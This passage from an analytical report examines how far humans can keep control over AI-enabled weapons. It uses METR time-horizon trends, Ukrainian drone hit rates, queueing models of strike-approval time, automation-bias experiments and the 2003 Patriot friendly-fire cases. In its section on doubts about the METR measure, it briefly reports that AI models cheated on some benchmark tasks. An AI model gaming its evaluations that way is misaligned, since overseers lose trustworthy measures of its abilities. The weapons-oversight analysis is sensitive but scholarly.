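They then checked whether known research could produce the predicted gain. A 10% higher muzzle velocity would add 0.08, bullets 80% heavier would add 0.16, and computerised aiming that extended the effective range by 70% would add 0.54. The total of 0.78 is very close to the forecast, but they thought effective range might grow by 50% to 100%, which puts the total between about 0.65 and 0.95. Another problem is that the curve had already reached about 6.5 by 2018, well above the best real rifle, so over 40% of the predicted gain would only bring rifles up to the curve's 2018 level.

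Kott and colleagues also used judgment in choosing the curve. A plain exponential fitted almost as well (R² = 0.942), but they rejected it because it gave rate of fire almost no weight, which is hard to reconcile with the effort armies have put into firing faster. Two exponentials joined at 1832 fitted slightly better than the curve they chose. They also tested the candidate curves by fitting them only to data available in 1800 or 1900 and predicting later weapons. Their preferred curve had the smallest average error of the five, about 11%. That is a decent result, although a real forecaster in 1800 wouldn't have known which four properties would still matter in 2015.

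The data cover only weapons that a single soldier can operate, so a trend fitted to them could not show the soldier's role shrinking. Yet about two thirds of the expected gain comes from computerised aiming, some of which uses AI. The index would rise by the same amount whether the soldier or the computer decided when to fire.

### The length of task that an AI can finish

For general-purpose AI, the best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure, METR put together 228 software tasks and timed professionals on them, typically with about four attempts per task. It averages the times of the successful attempts and relies on expert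 estimates where it has too few. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

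Three values published in 2026 show both the growth and the uncertainty. They come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and The Decoder.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

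METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Companies have released stronger models since.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year of the trend. In January 2026, METR put it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on which tasks are tested. Before METR revised its test suite that month, its estimate since 2023 was 165 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a more recent estimate of about 129 days.

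Small differences in the doubling time become very large ones over two years:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | A 16-hour horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | about 170 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | about 1,000 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 290 times | about 4,700 hours |

In working time, that is a month, half a year, or more than two years. An error in the starting value changes every figure in the last column by the same proportion, rather than compounding in this way. If the true horizon today is 8 hours, each figure halves.

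In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

### Raising the required success rate

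A model that fails half the time can be useful to a programmer, who can run it again, but someone choosing software for a weapon will want a much higher success rate. A model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

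METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The fitted curve still allows a rough calculation. The left side of METR's equation is 0 at 50% success, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%, so:

80% horizon: 137 ÷ 25 ≈ 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon

99% horizon: 5.5^(4.60 ÷ 1.39) ≈ 280 times shorter, or about 30 seconds

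The 30-second figure is a rough estimate, because the calculation extends the curve far beyond where METR has good data. If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, the 99% horizon will reach GPT-5's 50% level after growing by a factor of 280, or about eight doublings. That would happen nearly three years after GPT-5 at a four-month doubling time, and nearly five years after at seven months.

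An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some of them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With weapons, this distribution affects how much a second attempt helps. If two drones each miss half the time for unrelated reasons, both will miss only a quarter of the time. But a second drone doesn't help against a certain kind of camouflage if both drones carry software that always fails on it.

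A different standard of success can even change the growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. At the faster rate, the horizon would grow more than 6,000-fold in two years, which is so large that the trend probably shouldn't be extended that far.

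### Doubts about the measure

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian accept that the horizon has grown exponentially but question whether equal multiples represent equal progress. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

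The growth rate has held up better than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting, recent horizons fell by up to 20%. Cheating also inflates some results. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

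The larger doubt is whether test results carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration, as METR (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives figures on its own staff's use of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real-work figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converts scores from another index for the benchmark horizons and some of the tasks that staff assign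 may be impossible for anyone, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state the main result of its November update in the title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in one test useful, although they rate newer models "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Much of a military headquarters' work also depends on judgment. For example, staff officers have to decide which report to believe, and no program can quickly check whether they are right.

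### Hit rates in Ukraine

A model with a longer time horizon could help direct an attack or help engineers write better software for a drone. METR's chart doesn't measure either effect, so a forecaster also needs measurements from weapons themselves.

The best-known performance figures come from Ukraine and concern terminal guidance, the software that steers a small attack drone over the last stretch. Freedberg (2025), in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, reports that it raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, citing Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Azhnyuk, a drone-software maker, told the Kyiv Independent of a similar increase, from 20% to 80%, but this was a preliminary result from one brigade that used his company's products.

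These are field reports, and a controlled trial might show a smaller effect. The units that received the first guidance modules may have had the best pilots, whereas a trial would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to similar crews attacking similar targets on the same days. The modules were scarce. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts the number of AI-guided drones at about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine contracted in 2024.

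The baseline varies as well. Longterm Wiki's *Ukraine's AI Drones Are Now Actively Deployed in Combat* gives manual hit rates of 10% to 50% under jamming. An 80% hit rate is eight times the low end of that range but only 1.6 times the high end. The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 crash or lose their signal on the way, and 48 of the remaining 60 hit. The hit rate is 80% of the drones that reached a target but 48% of those launched, so a manufacturer and a supply officer could honestly report different rates.

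Extending such figures to a whole fleet adds another risk of error. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, and Breaking Defense (2025) expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if Ukraine succeeded. If guidance makes half the drones three or four times as likely to hit, a fleet of the same size would get only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. A twelvefold increase would also require about five or six times as many drones and an enemy that did not adapt.

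None of these rates measures whether the pilot marked the right target. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot known as Mex describes striking what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away, and says the drone could not have hit it without AI guidance. The strike would count as a hit even if the target had been something else.

### Recognition, swarms and air combat

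Better evidence on target recognition would bear more directly on human control, because recognition is the job the pilot still does. Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones whose software identifies military equipment in live video, according to Euromaidan Press. Azhnyuk's company has worked on tracking vehicles that drive through shadows and soldiers who hide among trees. These accounts establish that the functions exist, but they don't include the figure a forecaster needs most, which is how often the software mistakes something else for a target.

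There are even fewer public measurements of swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another. Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer on small groups of drones by 2025. But a count of missions doesn't show how much the drones decided for themselves, or how many drones a single operator could have handled without the software.

In 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from its sensors. DARPA didn't fly an AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16 until 2023, with safety pilots on board, and it didn't publish who won. A forecaster who extended only the simulator result would have missed this three-year delay and the remaining differences between a supervised test flight and combat.

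### Why performance drops outside the test

Even software that works exactly as well in combat as on the test range can produce far more mistakes there, because real targets are rarer. Suppose a program detects 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. These invented figures give:

Test range, 500 military vehicles among 1,000 objects: 450 correct alerts, 25 false, so 95% of alerts are right

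Battlefield, 20 military vehicles among 1,000 objects: 18 correct alerts, 49 false, so 27% of alerts are right

If the enemy then puts out 20 decoys that trigger alerts as often as real vehicles do, the share falls to 21%. The program could still be useful to a pilot, who can catch many of these errors by checking each alert, but unacceptable in a drone that attacks on its own alerts without that check.

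METR's tasks don't change to defeat the model that attempts them, but an enemy chooses decoys and camouflage after seeing what works. Crews on both sides in Ukraine, for example, have covered tanks with improvised metal shells, which alter the outline that a recognition program learned. Conditions also change without anyone intending it, through snow, smoke, or a move to another region. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) concluded that drones with machine learning could do the tasks they were trained for but needed people to adapt them to new or complex environments.

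Jamming cuts a drone off from large remote computers as well as from its pilot. The models at the top of METR's chart run in data centres. A small drone has to carry a processor that shares a battery with the motors, so it uses much smaller models. A longer time horizon for the largest models could still help if engineers used them to write and test the drone's software. The effect would be quicker updates, perhaps only after a delay.

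The lack of reliable data on strike results is a further constraint. A programming task comes with an automatic test of whether the answer is right, but the result of a drone strike is often hard to verify. An attack drone destroys its own camera on impact, the wreck may lie behind enemy lines, and the last frames of video often don't show whether the target was a working tank or a dummy. Cases where civilians were misidentified may never be recorded as errors, which makes it hard to train software to avoid those mistakes.

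### Engineers adapt too

Engineers are already working on many of these obstacles, and the war supplies them with data. When the enemy jams satellite navigation, drones can now find their way by comparing roads and rivers in the camera image with stored satellite pictures. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine has set up "one universal military dataset" with standard labels inside its Delta system. Bondar told the outlet that developers had also abandoned a single giant platform for small models, which they can train on very little data and update cheaply. If small models do the job and developers can deliver retrained versions within weeks, limited computing power and new kinds of camouflage are smaller obstacles.

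This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the obstacles are permanent, but it is weaker support for extending a hit-rate curve, because the enemy also learns from the war. Suppose AI guidance hits 80% of the time, and every six months the enemy finds a countermeasure that cuts this to 40% until engineers fix the software. The average hit rate over the six months is about 73% if the fix takes one month and about 53% if it takes four. The software could keep improving without raising the hit rate. To forecast performance in 2030, it may be better to track how long each side takes to recover from the other's last change than to track the hit rate, although armies have good reason to keep those times secret.

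Data from the war in Ukraine will also help most in places that resemble Ukraine, and less at sea or in a city where both sides drive the same kinds of pickup trucks.

To predict human control from any of these curves, forecasters need to know which part of the pilot's job the software takes over. So far, the measured gains in Ukraine come mostly from the final approach, after a person has chosen the target. The pilot still makes that choice but may lose the ability to call off the strike. Once the link to the drone is lost, a pilot who notices a red cross on the roof three seconds before impact cannot turn the drone aside.

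## Calculating how much time a human has for each decision

When software takes over part of a drone pilot's job, an army can let the pilot spend longer on the remaining tasks or assign the pilot more drones. Military planners have long wanted each pilot to control more drones. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes an effort to move from drones that often needed several operators each to one operator handling several drones.

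In American civil aviation, one person still may not fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations. In DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. While communications are offline, the ratio of people to aircraft stays the same, but the commander can't stop anything the aircraft do. To estimate human control from the ratio, a forecaster also needs to know how often each machine needs a decision and how long a decision takes.

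### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can run effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the person attends to something else. Interaction effort, which is easiest to picture as a time, is what it takes to get the robot going again. One robot takes up a share of the person's attention equal to interaction time divided by the sum of both times, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

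fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a person spends 20 seconds on each interaction with a robot, which then runs unattended for 60 seconds (its neglect time). Each robot takes up a quarter of the person's time, so the person can run 4 robots. If better software extends the neglect time to 580 seconds, the same person can run 30 robots, still spending 20 seconds on each interaction.

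Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction effort grows with the number of robots. The person has to pick the robot that most needs help, then work out where it is and what it was doing. They thought regaining this context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. If regaining context doubled the interaction time in the example to 40 seconds, fan-out would drop from 30 to about 15.

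In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with groups of eight people who raced to find targets in simulated mazes, each with 18 robots available. On average they kept about 1.5 of the simplest robots moving in a cluttered maze, and about 9 of the smartest in a more open one. Estimates based on neglect times measured in advance were higher. The players often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it. For the same reasons, an engineer who times a drone on a test range will probably overestimate how many drones an operator can run.

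Fan-out measures productivity. A landmine works for decades without attention, so by the fan-out formula one soldier could run any number of them. A forecast of human control therefore has to start instead from the time a person has for each decision.

### The time budget

If every machine has to ask before it strikes, the average time available is:

seconds per decision = 60 × reviewers ÷ (machines × requests per machine per minute)

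If one reviewer oversees 30 machines and each machine sends a request every ten minutes, three requests arrive each minute and the reviewer has 20 seconds for each. The fan-out example did this calculation in reverse, finding how many robots one operator could handle if each ran for 580 seconds and then needed 20 seconds of the operator's attention. With 300 machines, the reviewer has 2 seconds per request. These inputs and those in the calculations below are illustrative.

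Adding nine reviewers would restore the 20 seconds per decision, but software that screens the requests would be cheaper. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes AI agents that turn one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for up to five drones. One agent per drone verifies what that drone's camera detects. The paper reports 255 simulated missions but no tests with human operators.

Suppose similar agents handled nine out of ten strike requests from the 300 machines. The reviewer would have 20 seconds for each of the rest, whether the agents approved or rejected the requests they handled. If the agents rejected them as false alarms, a person would still approve every strike, but if the agents approved them, most strikes would go ahead without any human decision.

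### Requests that have to wait

If requests arrived exactly 20 seconds apart, a reviewer could spend 15 seconds on each without falling behind. They arrive irregularly, so some have to wait. Suppose three requests a minute arrive at random, reviews average 15 seconds, and the chance to strike lasts 30 seconds. The reviewer can finish four reviews a minute, one more than arrives on average, but a request that arrives during another review still loses part of its 30 seconds to waiting.

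To see how many reviews finish in time, start with the length of the queue, counting the request under review. It grows at a rate of three a minute and, unless it is empty, shrinks at four a minute. Over a long period it must go from one request to two as often as it goes from two back to one, so a length of two must be three quarters as common as a length of one. The same holds at every step. A new request therefore finds nobody ahead of it a quarter of the time, and each review completed after that has a one in four chance of being its own. At four completed reviews a minute, its answer comes at an average rate of one a minute. That rate is simply the difference between the reviews the person can finish and the requests that arrive:

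share finished within t minutes = 1 − e^(−(reviews possible per minute − requests per minute) × t)

Three requests a minute: 1 − e^(−(4 − 3) × 0.5) ≈ 39%

One request a minute: 1 − e^(−(4 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 78%

Here e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that the reviewer takes requests in order and finishes even those that have expired. Someone who skipped expired requests would do better. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

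| Example | Share finished within 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Three requests a minute, reviews averaging 15 seconds | 39% |
| Same, but every review takes exactly 15 seconds | 53% |
| Same, but a second reviewer shares the queue | 82% |
| Same, but reviews average 18 seconds | 15% |
| One request a minute, reviews averaging 15 seconds | 78% |

The weapon's default determines what happens to the other 61% in the first row. If it holds fire when no one answers, the person keeps control and the army loses those targets. If it fires unless someone objects, 61% of the attacks go ahead before anyone has finished checking them. A commander who keeps losing targets has a reason to change the default, and can do so without buying new weapons.

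### What operators managed in trials

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in an attack on enemy air defences. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue for the operator's attention, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. In the example with 30 robots, cuts of that size would leave between about 10 and 19.

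The 36% cut came with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version recommended changes to the schedule, and operators became so absorbed in improving it that they missed other problems. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the long unnoticed waits are a serious problem for the queue calculation, which assumes the reviewer sees every request. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, and the reviewer with three requests a minute is busy 75% of the time.

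DARPA's OFFSET trials seem to support much higher numbers. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, two commanders wearing virtual-reality headsets directed swarms of drones and ground robots at a US Army training site, often with about 100 machines, some of them simulated. The researchers estimated workload partly from heart rate, breathing and speech, and about 3% of 12,181 estimates counted as overload. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came while the commander was struggling with a faulty network, not while most of the swarm was in the air.

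A commander with 100 robots has 0.6 seconds per minute for each one, so the commanders in the trials did not check every robot. They launched mission plans made beforehand and gave orders to groups. In Oregon State University's account of the trials, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. Picking out individual vehicles was much harder, and one commander reported feeling "red lined" when the job required it continually.

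The trials are good evidence that a trained person can keep 100 robots busy, but weak evidence about decisions to attack. Both commanders had helped develop the system. Printed tags that the robots could easily read stood in for enemies and civilians, so nobody had to judge a blurry image. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers had to use an existing model to estimate visual workload, which is probably the part of the workload that matters most for someone checking targets.

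The numbers are lower when people try to track individual drones. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots could follow 5 to 10 drones, but with more they mostly reacted to alerts. A report that one person "supervises" 15 drones could leave out this change.

The number of drones can also change during a mission, as some crash and others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one that had vanished. People were less accurate when a clip had eight more drones than the one before it than when the number had stayed the same. After small decreases, they tended to report a higher workload than the new number alone would explain. Twenty drones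 are therefore harder to watch straight after twelve than after twenty, and a fixed ratio doesn't account for this. Approving a strike is very different from spotting a missing dot, but a reviewer whose swarm suddenly grows may well have the same trouble.

### Bursts, batches and fatigue

The queue formula treats requests as unrelated, but drones that spot the same convoy will all send requests at once. If 12 requests arrive together every 12 minutes, the average is still one a minute, and the formula gave 78% finished within 30 seconds at that rate. But if each review takes exactly 15 seconds, only two of the 12, or 17%, finish in that time. An enemy could use decoys to cause such bursts. Simulators can include them. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator in which a single operator directs aircraft, boats and underwater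 vehicles while several enemies attack simultaneously.

The reviewer could also approve all 12 requests with one click. One good look may be enough if the requests concern 12 tanks in a column, but if they concern 12 vehicles scattered across a town, a 20-second look gives each less than two seconds. The log will record 12 human approvals in both cases.

Fatigue has a large effect on a queue that is already close to capacity. On two of the OFFSET shifts, a commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 on a 100-point scale in about two hours. In the queue example, a tired reviewer who takes 18 seconds instead of 15 finishes 15% of requests in time instead of 39%, and at 20 seconds the backlog grows without limit. A tired reviewer might instead speed up by looking less carefully, which would improve every number in the model but make the reviews worse. Only experiments on people's judgment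 can show how much worse.

### The argument from machine speed

Some people expect human review of individual strikes to disappear because war will become too fast for it. They argue that a side whose machines wait for a person will lose to one whose machines act at once. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes a version of this argument from Alex Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, who predicts that forces with AI agents will win before weaker opponents "even grasp that the game is under way". Project Ploughshares denies that this is inevitable and calls it a choice that policy and law can shape.

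The queue formula supports part of the argument. With one request a minute, the reviewer finishes 78% of reviews within 30 seconds but only 39% within 10. Tripling the number of requests while keeping the 30-second window would also lower the share to 39%. Against a salvo of missiles, even a large team of reviewers may be too slow.

Many attacks leave more time for review. If a drone takes ten minutes to reach a parked truck, a 20-second review adds about 3% to the time, or nothing if someone does it during the flight. The argument that human review is too slow is therefore strong for defence against fast weapons but weak for planned strikes on stationary targets. A forecaster needs an estimate of how many decisions have short windows, not just a general claim about the pace of future war.

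Faster machines also need people more often. When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times faster, fan-out (the number of robots one person can control) fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because each robot ran into trouble sooner. An army that wants faster drones and fewer operators can get both only by leaving more decisions to software. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, list speed among the advantages the American military hopes to gain from autonomy, but warn that it also increases the risk of unintended escalation. That risk gives governments a reason to keep some decisions slow, although a crew under attack may not find it persuasive.

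### Approving missions instead of strikes

The time budget assumes that a person decides on each strike, but a commander can set limits before launch and leave the individual strikes to the machines. Anyone who accepts this as human control will think the figure of two seconds per strike measures the wrong thing.

Take the 300 machines again, and divide them into ten groups of 30 that fly half-hour missions. A commander who approves each mission has ten decisions to make every half hour, or three minutes for each. That is 90 times as long as two seconds. But if each machine still finds a target every ten minutes, a mission includes 90 strikes, and three minutes divided by 90 is two seconds. In general:

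seconds per approval = seconds per strike × strikes covered by one approval

Approving missions rather than individual targets lets a commander use the same amount of attention differently. If the targets are warships in an empty stretch of sea, three minutes spent checking that no other ships are due will protect more people than 90 two-second glances at targets. If they are pickup trucks in a town, the differences between a fighter's truck and a farmer's may not be visible until a drone is overhead, long after the commander has approved the mission.

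The commander's side can give each strike more attention by planning in advance, when no window is about to close. Two planners working for three hours on the ten missions provide 21,600 seconds, or 24 seconds for each of the 900 strikes. Advance planning is a real answer to the argument from machine speed, and the OFFSET commanders worked in much this way. But one of them said that although launching a plan took little effort, there was no real way to amend it when new threats appeared.

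Plans also go out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a half-hour mission is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. For a five-minute mission it is about 4%, but the commander then has six times as many missions to approve and only 30 seconds for each. A recall order could spare a vehicle that enters after launch, as long as the link works and someone is watching for civilian vehicles. A person watching 300 cameras can give each one an average of only a fifth of a second per minute.

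## Evidence on how well people oversee automated weapons

An operator with plenty of time can still approve a bad strike, so a forecast of human control also needs evidence on how people respond when a machine recommends force. They may accept advice they should reject (automation bias) or reject advice they should accept (algorithm aversion). Experiments let researchers compare people's decisions with a known right answer, but nobody can get hurt. Evidence from wars, where the stakes are real, is limited because armies keep most of the records secret.

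### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment, which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After they answered, a "team member" recommended an answer, and they could keep or change their own.

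The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. These three variables made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because half the advice was wrong, it contradicted about half of all answers, however accurate the participant was. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

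Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to trust it most, because beginners tend to overestimate what they know. Their statistical model gives these chances that a participant would change an answer after advice from the AI:

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
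| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (using AI, programming) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are modest, and the right-hand column includes only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly. Other effects were smaller. Harder rounds raised the rate of changed answers by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7. Each correct answer during practice lowered it by about one point.

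Changing an answer doesn't necessarily show automation bias, since half the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment is better evidence of who relies on a machine than of how often that reliance does harm.

### Cadets, soldiers and trainee officers

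Experiments with military participants provide more direct evidence. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

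The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. The same way of counting affects another result, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. The paper counts 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice:

702 people × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice = 1,560

The 45% therefore seems to include people who had no reason to change their answer because it was already right, so it probably overstates algorithm aversion by a lot. Kahn and colleagues caution that they can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

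The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it may not come from their training. They were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the comparison group, and they took the test three years later, when AI was far more familiar. The comparison adjusts for practice scores but can't adjust for every other difference between people who choose West Point and those who don't. The cadets were right to consider how well an adviser had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

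In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested soldiers from an army that already uses such software. They built a replica of a military targeting program and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

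That result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the software proposes. But it only shows whether people trust software more or less than an officer, and they could trust software less and still approve most of its mistakes. More detail also made participants more willing to accept the software's proposals, which is an improvement only if the proposals are good.

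In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al. (2026) asked 81 trainee officers in Australia to play a gunner protecting colleagues. In each clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, a stranger produced a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels made no significant difference for the first 54 trainees, so the team blurred the clips for the other 27 and again found no significant difference.

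With a wrong label on the screen, trainees made the correct decision about 94% of the time when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the stranger held an oddly shaped camera. Most of them shot the person with the camera. The labels' lack of influence was therefore partly a drawback, because a correct label didn't significantly reduce this mistake.

Twenty-seven people are too few to rule out a real effect in poor visibility, and some trainees found the clips slow. Many also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, and they would have less reason to do so with a product that makes few mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. If that holds for weapons, people will get worse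 at catching a machine's mistakes as it makes fewer of them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses radar and software to classify approaching objects and can run much of an engagement automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both airmen, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a third friendly jet bombed a Patriot radar that was mistakenly tracking it, and that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Two of the eleven engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

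The inquiries into the Tornado agreed on much of what happened but emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, and found that the crew that shot it down had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British defence ministry also pointed to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the jet (The Register, 2004). British investigators added that the software's description of a radar-seeking missile was so broad that a Tornado coming in to land matched it.

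The crew had the authority to hold fire but only poor information with which to question the computer. If they had hesitated and the object had been a missile, they might have died. Their control was close to nominal, even though no one had broken a rule.

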